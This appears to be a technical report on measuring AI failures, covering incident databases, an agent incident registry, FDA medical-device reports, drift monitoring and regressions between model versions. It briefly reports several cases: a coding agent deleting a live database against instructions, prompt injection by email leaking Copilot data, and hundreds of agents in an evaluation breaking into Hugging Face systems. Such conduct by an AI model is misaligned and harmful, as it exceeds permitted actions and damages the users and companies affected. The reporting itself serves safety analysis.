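Many incidents aren't failures in the engineering sense. McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the database's founders rejected words such as "failures" and "malfunctions" because these leave out intended harms. Deepfake fraud is an intended harm, and the software usually does what the fraudster wants. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025, about a quarter of the database.

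The database is growing faster than it used to. It had just over 1,000 reports in late 2020 and 6,173 by 14 May 2026. Editors added about 73 reports a month up to October 2025 and about 125 a month after that. Some of the increase may reflect the editors' own work. By July 2026, the lead editor had contributed 3,336 reports, while anonymous contributors had sent in 934 in total.

### What a rising count can mean

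The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{failures per use} \times \text{share of failures reported}.$$

Suppose a database receives 40 reports about a system in a year when people use it 10 million times. The next year the database receives 60 reports, but use has tripled to 30 million, so reports per million uses have fallen from four to two.

Even with good usage figures, an analyst needs to know how the third term, the share of failures reported, changed before concluding that the failure rate also halved. If that share stayed the same, the failure rate did halve. If growing press interest doubled the share, the failure rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level. If journalists lost interest and the share fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the failure rate doubled.

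Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate use from harm in conversations where US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that 2.4 million of the 4 million these conversations in 2024 were harmful, and 4 million of the 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

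That fall is less informative than it looks, because nobody counted the harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of conversations by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's figures for its models, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. The number of users therefore cancels out of the ratio, leaving an average of OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, which may be harder than ordinary ones. Their simulation of the uncertainty gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and 10% that both had risen. The remaining 31% was too close to classify.

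They also searched the AIID for the same kind of harm and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were general accounts. Two of the general accounts covered thousands of cases each, so the software that read the entries put the 2025 total at between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The increase is threefold if only entries about individual people count, sixfold if all entries count, and at least five-thousandfold if every case counts.

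Duplicates can also inflate incident counts. In the OECD's separate news-based monitor, matches rose from eight to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Attention, delay and silence

Self-driving cars offer a rare check on news-based records, because California required companies to report every collision in testing. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, so the AIID count accounted for less than 2% of the variation in collisions. Allowing for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

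The mismatch probably has other causes besides media selection. The database isn't limited to California, and counts this small vary a lot by chance, so even a random sample of the collisions wouldn't have matched the trend in the total exactly. Whatever the causes, an analyst couldn't have recovered the collision trend from the news.

Incidents per million autonomous miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). It therefore weakly supports Abraham and colleagues' view that more driving, rather than worse safety, explains the number of incidents.

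Reporting delays distort the most recent part of any trend. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in a report, whereas the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A drop in self-driving incidents over the last few months may only mean that the reports haven't arrived yet.

Publicity about incidents can also lead to more reports. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 post on the database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported fraud "on an industrial scale", attributing the finding to a study. Such coverage may lead readers to notice and submit more cases, even if the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

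Other failures never become news. Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harms. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice may never appear in such a database.

### What the reports can support

Zheng and colleagues conclude that incident data can help explain why systems fail but can't give the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many incidents go unreported. Hong and colleagues found that the most common causes include prediction errors, poor data, bias and adversarial attacks. Pan and colleagues would use incident narratives only to build a classification of causes.

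A single well-documented incident shows that a type of failure can happen, and the number of verified cases is a minimum for the true total. Even a ranking of causes needs caution, because outsiders can recognise some causes more easily than others. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, treats uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details as unavoidable.

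### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a more detailed collection for AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record includes a quotation that supports the claim, taken from a source they could retrieve. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

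Kumar and colleagues separate harm that occurred from harm that someone only showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. The registry lists this as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues code that case as demonstrated because they found no documented harm to a customer.

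| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm, but that share depends on how much researchers publish. If they published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, and the same small proportion of these involved harm, the share would fall to about 24% even if no agent had become safer.

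The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Among generative systems that themselves took the action, 8% of the records about assistants involve realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Most of this difference comes from how the events became public, so it does not show that autonomy makes agents much more dangerous. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, 6 of the 7 about assistants and 30 of the 33 about fully autonomous agents involve realized harm.

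A few publishers also have a large influence on the results. One security research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. Leaving it out raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The Agent Incident Registry (2026) warns on its website that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

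Kumar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no independent measure of agreement. For 390 records, the sources don't show whether safeguards worked, and the tools available to the agent are unknown in all 487. The authors' employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and classify incidents.

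The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns. None of the registry's 92 safety failures involved an attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. Test designers could add cases in which an agent deletes files or publishes something without hostile prompting, though they can't use the registry to estimate how often such failures happen in use.

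### One attack or 700 failures

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* lists the attack as one incident, and Kumar and colleagues' rules also give a campaign a single record, whatever its size. But an analyst could reasonably count 700 failures, one for each agent.

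To see how this choice affects a rate, suppose the developer had run 1,000 evaluations of this size (an invented number), totaling 1.2 million agent runs, and this was the only attack.

| What counts as a failure | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | 1 per 1,000 evaluations | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| Each agent, treated as independent | 583 per million agent runs | 541 to 628 |
| Each agent, grouped by attack | 583 per million agent runs | 15 to 3,250 |

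The second interval is far too narrow because it counts 700 agents that took part in the same attack as 700 separate pieces of evidence. The third uses the same rate but is based on only one attack, and it assumes that any other attack would also involve 700 agents. If attacks vary in size, the uncertainty is even greater.

If the agents' outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,200 runs in one evaluation would give about as much information as three independent runs, using the earlier formula for related answers in a conversation.

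The choice also affects trends. If a database normally receives 30 incidents a month, counting the attack once barely changes July's total, while counting 700 failures raises it to about 24 times the normal level. But a single count hides the scale, since an attack by two agents would be counted the same way. The best solution is to record one event and the number of agents involved, so analysts can model the frequency and size of attacks separately.

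Calculating a rate also requires the number of agents that could have taken part. According to Globaia, tens of thousands were launched in the evaluation. Seven hundred agents would be 58% of 1,200 but 3.5% of 20,000. Most incidents have no agreed total, unlike the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs.

### What reporting laws ask for

Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main laws that require companies to report AI incidents.

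| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A few developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

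A serious event triggers each of these duties. Mengesha and colleagues mention no requirement in any of the three laws to report how much people used the system. They also find no duty to publish the reports, so outside analysts may lack the incident count as well as the amount of use. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

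The EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. That monitoring could naturally include usage figures, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Regulators can require both the failure counts and the usage figures needed to calculate a rate. Under California's rules for self-driving tests, companies had to report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year.

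Pan and colleagues' earlier proposal for field logs covers much of what a usable record would need. They also want logs to show which permissions the system checked, when people intervened and whether the system recovered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also considers what reports on agents should include and which logs companies should keep. The problems described above suggest the following minimum for a usable record.

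| Field | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Type of event, severity and who judged it | Separate malfunctions from misuse, and real harm from demonstrations |
| Dates of the event and the report | Correct for reporting delays |
| Model version, tools, permissions and other configuration | Compare like with like |
| One identifier per event, with the number of systems and people involved | Count a coordinated failure once without hiding its size |
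| Repair and its date | Check whether failures became rarer afterwards |
| Amount of use in the same period, by version | Calculate a rate |

The last field can't come from incident reports alone, because an operator with no incidents doesn't file any. Suppose ten companies each handle a million requests, and one reports two failures while the other nine have none. That company's figures alone give a rate of two failures per million requests, but the rate across all ten is 0.2 per million. So every operator would have to report its use at regular intervals, even when nothing went wrong.

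## Field records of medical AI

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report serious failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports. Because the law requires these reports, they are more regular than incident collections based on news stories, but they do not show how often a device was used. Some hospital systems have that information because they store every prediction a model made, along with what later happened to the patient.

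### What a device report and a recall record

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. As Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain, a malfunction counts only if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Health professionals and patients can also report voluntarily, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*

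The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists its main fields: the device and its maker, the type of event, the dates, and a written account that may include the maker's investigation.

A raw count of reports can overstate or understate the number of events, because the FDA sometimes receives several reports of a single incident and some makers may send one summary that covers many similar malfunctions. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for such summaries.

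A recall is a manufacturer's voluntary action to correct a device that violates FDA law, or to remove it from the market. A software correction can be a recall, so the product may stay in use throughout. The recall date is when the company decided to act, which may be long after the first failure.

### A few products, and often no sign of the AI

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes had 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275, mainly for wrong readings. In the paper's own table, the four product codes with the most reports have only 82% of the total, so its claim that over 98% of reports came from fewer than five devices can't be right.

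These two products may not be worse than the others. Their makers may report more diligently, as Babic and colleagues point out. Users can also check both products' answers, since a laboratory can identify a microbe by another method and a patient can take a second reading.

Other analysts started from different lists of devices and got different totals. The second row comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), and the third from Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

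| Analysis | AI devices on the list | Reports | Type of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | 91% malfunctions, 2 deaths |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489 | 94% malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Reuters, 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 | At least 1,401 | At least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |

The event types need checking against the written accounts. Both deaths in the first row were of people who used the glucose monitor. One person's family said the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing suggested the device was involved in the other death.

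Few field reports on medical AI show that the AI itself failed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports filed between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm. An error in the algorithm was the main cause in only 25 reports. Most of the others concerned the data that reached the algorithm, such as a mammography scan that stopped halfway. A single mammography system accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of them. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

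Missing fields limit the statistics further. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of the reports on AI devices had no event date, compared with 22% for devices in general, and that none of the AI device reports gave an event location. Without an event date, an analyst can't place a failure in a recurrent-event record or match it to a software version.

### When reports rise and use is unknown

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, is a useful case for examining what a rising number of reports can show. Reuters found that the FDA received eight reports about the device in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021 and at least 100 in the roughly four years after, about a ninefold increase in the yearly rate.

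Reuters gives no count of operations, so the change in the rate per operation is unknown. Publicity may also have prompted some of the reports. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a 2026 analysis of a device without AI, lists both "stimulated reporting" and under-reporting among MAUDE's weaknesses. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a link.

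Some analysts measure exposure in calendar time instead of use. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) fits event rates to 8,617 reports on devices that remove blood clots, again without AI, and measures exposure by the number of years in which each maker had reports. These rates can rank types of event by how often companies report them, but they don't measure the risk per procedure, so a widely used device will have a high rate even if it is safe.

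### A survival curve for recalls

Survival analysis suits the time from a device's clearance to its first recall. The FDA publishes both dates, and devices with no recall by the end of the study are censored.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, took this approach with 950 AI devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Most of the devices were fairly new, so that percentage understates the long-run risk. Using a survival curve to allow for this, the paper estimates that 8.2% of devices are recalled within five years. The last column below, calculated from the published curve, shows how the risk changes with device age.

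| Time since clearance | Still without a recall at the end | First recalls per 100 devices per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.5 |
| Second and third years | 93.5% | 1.6 |
| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | 0.9 |

The risk of recall could fall over time because makers correct early defects in their products. It could also fall if every device had a constant risk but some had a much higher one, because the riskiest devices would be recalled first. Ren and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. In their Weibull model, which adjusts for differences between devices, a typical device's predicted chance of having been recalled rises from 0.31% at 30 days to 3.69% at a year. That increase is almost exactly proportional to time, as expected under a constant hazard.

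Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for devices in general. That comparison is weaker evidence than the survival curve. The study ended in November 2024, so any recall it recorded for a device cleared in 2023 had to be an early one, and a list with many new devices will show a large share of early recalls whatever the devices' quality. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

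The 60 devices had 182 recalls between them, but these are not 182 separate failures, because the researchers counted a recall notice once for every device it covered. Across all 950 devices, the variance of the recall counts per device is about nine times the mean, so a Poisson model with the same rate for every device would fit the data poorly. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost function caused 44.

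Public companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be responsible. Public companies may also sell more copies to more hospitals, which gives each defect more chances to be found. The survival curve counts a product with ten installed copies the same as one with 100,000. It therefore describes companies' recall decisions, and the failure rate per patient remains unknown.

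Devices that were clinically tested before clearance seem less likely to be recalled, though the size of the effect is unclear. In Lee and colleagues' data, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it. Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other differences, the predicted one-year risks were 4.9% and 3.7%, with wide, overlapping ranges.

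Hardware explains part of the difference in recall rates between devices. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device, but 2.1% of the stand-alone programs.

Ren and colleagues' model also includes the types of problem reported for each device after its release, but it wrongly treats them as known from the first day. If the FDA clears a device in 2020 and a hospital reports a problem in 2022, the model counts the problem from 2020. Some of the problems come from European safety notices, in which makers announce corrective actions, so a notice used to predict a recall may reflect the same decision as the recall itself. For a device with a usage problem in those notices and no clinical study, the model puts the one-year recall risk at 49%, with a 95% range from 10% to 98%. Nobody could have used that figure at clearance, because the notice didn't exist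 yet. The standard remedy is to let the variable for a problem change from 0 to 1 on the date of the report.

### Why a wrong prediction rarely becomes a report

A cancer-detection program that finds 90% of tumours will miss 1,000 of them in scans of 10,000 patients with cancer. That is more than the 943 reports Babic and colleagues found for all 823 devices over 14 years. Most wrong predictions must therefore go unreported.

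Clinicians correct many of the harmful recommendations that medical AI makes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, or 7.8%. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, so about two-fifths were left out. A clinician who spots bad advice and ignores it has no injury to report. The review could give a rate because people checked a known number of visits, including those in which nobody had complained. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, so the rate of harmful advice should not be read as the rate at which patients were harmed.

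Other errors may go unreported because they come to light too late. If software misses a small tumour in January and another scan shows it in October, someone has to go back to the first scan, check what the software marked and decide that it should have marked the tumour. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 review protocol, lists the failure to connect harm with a device among the causes of under-reporting, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting.

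One MAUDE report describes a patient who had a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow to the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. A new scan showed that the first result was wrong. The manufacturer investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. Without the second scan, the missed diagnosis would probably have gone undetected and never appeared in MAUDE.

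Many wrong predictions don't fit the legal definition of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. One in five such patients should be healthy, so this case alone doesn't show that the device is faulty. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty, but no report about a single patient could show that, so the oracle for a risk score has to examine a group.

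### Drift as degradation data

The nearest thing to degradation data in medical AI is a record of *performance drift*, a change in a model's accuracy after its release.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of a hospital that used it. Epic, a supplier of medical record systems, had developed the model and reported an area under the curve of up to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. This single measurement could not show whether the model had declined or had never worked well at that hospital.

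In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed one model over several years. The US Veterans Health Administration uses it to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and staff treat the tenth of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. The study covers 7.2 million veterans and about 5.5 million scores a year. The formula dates from 2016 and went into service in January 2019. The researchers applied it unchanged to every year of the study.

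| Scores from December | Patients with the outcome | Average predicted risk | Flagged patients with the outcome | Patients with the outcome whom the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 14% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues emphasize that positive predictive value (the fourth column) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that the higher false positive rate produced 18,288 more false positives. But the model always flags 10% of patients, so when the outcome is rarer, fewer flagged patients have it. If the model had kept finding the same share of cases, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced positive predictive value to about 14.4%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the outcome becoming rarer during the pandemic, and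 the model ranked patients about as well as before.

The second and third columns show a real deterioration. In 2016, the average predicted risk matched the share of patients who had the outcome. By 2020, the model overestimated that share by about a quarter. A hospital that only needs to know which patients to call first could keep using the model, but one that uses the predicted risks to plan beds should recalibrate it.

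The researchers measured the same model every year, so these results have the form of degradation data, but they would be a poor basis for extrapolation. Performance was steady for three years and then changed in one step, so a curve fitted to the first three points would not have predicted the change. The results also cover only one model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of kidney injury predictions in which drift varied and updating the model improved its performance.

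More frequent measurements make it easier to tell when a change happened. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center checked two live models every month. One model predicted whether patients would return to hospital. The researchers divided the number of patients who returned by the number predicted, a ratio that should stay near 1. The count left out patients who went to a different hospital, so a ratio below 1 could result from incomplete records as well as from the model predicting too many returns.

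### Sequential monitoring with a cumulative-sum chart

Anyone monitoring a monthly figure has to decide when a bad month is due to more than chance. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time so that a modest but lasting change stands out.

Suppose radiologists re-read 200 randomly chosen scans each week that an AI system has marked as clear. They normally find two missed abnormalities, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the average doubles to four. It picks a reference value halfway between, $k = 3$. If $x_t$ is the number of misses in week $t$, the chart's value is

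$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

The chart starts at zero, rises when a week has more than three misses and never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later decline in performance. The hospital investigates when $C_t$ reaches a limit $h$, here 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Chart value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

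The alarm sounds in week 7. No single week was extraordinary, but three high weeks out of four were enough.

A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the averages are as follows.

| Limit $h$ | Weeks between false alarms, at two misses a week | Weeks to detect a rise to four misses a week |
|---|---|---|
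| 2 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 85 | 4.2 |
| 6 | About 410 | 6.2 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 6 leaves errors undetected for two more weeks but makes false alarms almost five times rarer. A single hospital might accept a false alarm every year and a half, but a manufacturer monitoring 100 hospitals would have about 60 a year at a limit of 4 and about 13 at a limit of 6.

The delays in the table apply only if the radiologists re-read the scans in the same week. The veterans' model predicts events over 90 days, so a chart of its errors would lag by about 13 weeks. If misses come in groups, for example because one scanner produces poor images, the counts will be overdispersed and false alarms will be more frequent than the table suggests.

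The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of limit. A chart of false positives among flagged veterans would have crossed its limit during the pandemic, although the model still ranked patients as well as before. A second chart, of the share of cases the model found, would have stayed within its limit, and the two together would have indicated that outcomes had changed.

### Treatment that makes a correct alert look false

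When doctors prevent an event that a model predicted, the correct alert can look like a false alarm in the record. Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of those cases. The record then shows 20 patients who deteriorated and 80 apparent false alarms, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 20% when it was 40%.

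The distortion can also look like drift. If the staff become better at responding and prevent three-quarters of the cases, the apparent share falls to 10%, even though the model has not changed and more patients are doing well. A model retrained on these records would learn that patients with these warning signs usually recover, and it might stop flagging them.

Hospitals can correct for this in several ways, each with its own cost.

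- **Silent alerts.** The system records some alerts, chosen at random, without showing them to staff. If one alert in ten is silent, 1,000 alerts give 100 patients whose care the system didn't affect, enough to estimate the 40% to within about ten percentage points. This is ethical only while doctors honestly don't know whether the alerts help. A trial period before launch, in which every alert is silent, avoids the problem but soon goes out of date.
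- **Weighting untreated patients.** Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients are severely ill, with a 60% risk, and the rest have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 40 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among the 40 untreated patients, 12 deteriorate, or 30%, which is too low because doctors left mostly mild cases untreated. Counting each untreated severe case five times and each mild one $50/30$ times restores the original mix and gives 40%. The method fails if doctors acted on something that isn't in the record, such as how ill a patient looked.
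- **Counting treatment as an outcome.** An alert for sepsis counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis or receives antibiotics for it. This is easy to calculate, but a false alert that leads to unnecessary antibiotics also counts as correct.

The veterans' data allow a rough check for this effect. Between the first and last years, the rate of the outcome fell by 22% among patients the model flagged and by 21% among the rest. If care prompted by the scores had prevented many admissions, the rate would have fallen more in the flagged group. Such care therefore explains little of this model's apparent drift.

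### Rules on model changes and monitoring

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For AI devices, the FDA can approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. TechTarget reports that at the end of 2024 the FDA finalized guidance with non-binding recommendations intended to simplify the approval of AI devices.

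These plans should produce dated versions, each with a test result, which would provide the repair dates that the California driving records lacked. Such dates would be useful for many products, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. But a test before release measures accuracy on a chosen set of cases, and the plans don't require makers to publish failures per scan afterwards. Makers can also correct faults through software updates that they don't label as recalls. These updates don't enter the recall record, and Lee and colleagues had to leave them out.

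In the European Union, the medical device regulation requires manufacturers to publish safety notices about their corrective actions. Manufacturers will also have to report adverse events once the reporting module of EUDAMED, the EU's shared database, is in service, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). The paper also reports that the amount of detail varied between countries and even between reports, and that device classifications had no code for AI.

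Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices also send the FDA an update every three months. Makers would report whether the training data or the conditions of use had changed substantially, and how the device had performed, including whether it gave similar patients similar results. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each incident report to include the software version, what the user did with the output and, where it can be defined, the amount of use.

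The amount of use should be easy to record, because software can count its own analyses. Finding out which analyses were wrong is harder. Suppose a maker reported that version 3.2 had processed 40,000 scans in a quarter, and that specialists had re-read a random sample of 500 and found ten errors. The estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.7%.

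## Successive model versions: does repair make failures rarer?

An error rate measured on version 3.2 of a program doesn't automatically apply to version 3.3. Reliability-growth models assume the newer version is better, but an update to an AI system often retrains or replaces the whole model, so it can create errors as well as correct them.

### Regression errors

A *regression error*, or *negative flip*, is an error that the new version makes on an input the old version handled correctly. Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92%, and testers run both versions on the same 1,000 images.

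| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update corrected errors on 5% of the images and introduced errors on 3%, but the accuracy scores show only the net gain of 2 percentage points. Of the updated model's 80 errors, 30 are new.

Some users may be worse off with the new version. Suppose a company has learned which kinds of image the old version gets wrong and sends all of those to its staff. The old version made no errors on the remaining 900 images, while the new one gets 30 of them wrong, or 3.3%. A company that has adapted its work more carefully to the old version gains less from the fixes and loses more from the new errors.

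Running both versions on the same images also gives a more precise comparison. The comparison depends only on the 80 images whose result changed, and their 50-to-30 split is 2.2 standard errors from an even split. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each version, the same gain would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Testers need correct labels only for the images on which the two versions disagree, since identical answers are either both right or both wrong. This reduction in labelling is mostly lost with language models, because they rarely word an answer the same way twice.

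### Image classifiers

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured regression errors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are networks of the same family, and ResNet-50 is the larger. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Change | Old error rate | New error rate | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
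| ResNet-18 trained a second time | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 replaced by ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Twice as many training images per class | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the growth models. Nobody repaired anything between those two versions, yet about 13% of the images were classified correctly by one and incorrectly by the other. Many of a network's errors seem to depend on the random numbers used in training, so another training run replaces them with different errors.

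Developers can reduce this exchange. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. In the upgrade to ResNet-50, this cut the newly wrong share from 4.9% to 2.9%, but raised the new network's overall error rate from 25.9% to 26.3%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks cut the newly wrong share to 1.6%, but the combined system was about 16 times as large. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) has a similar trade-off. It protects a classifier's performance on old classes when developers add new ones, but the classifier may learn the new classes less well.

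### Language-model updates

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of small open models, with newer versions released in 2024 and 2025. They report regression errors as a share of the questions the old version answered correctly, whereas Yan and colleagues report them as a share of all inputs. The table gives both shares for three of the comparisons. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions with up to ten options.

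| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Newly wrong, of all questions | Newly wrong, of those previously right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | About 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 9.2% | 29.1% |

The GSM8K result is close to the invented example above, with accuracy rising from about 91% to 94%. The MMLU-Pro rates are much higher, partly because some of the old versions' correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new version is unlikely to repeat. The models had to choose an option without first working through the problem, and the old versions were right on only 32% to 42% of the questions.

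Sheng and Lu found that, for multiple-choice questions, regression errors occurred mostly where the old version was already unsure. This pattern was much weaker for mathematics and programming. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points (three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems.

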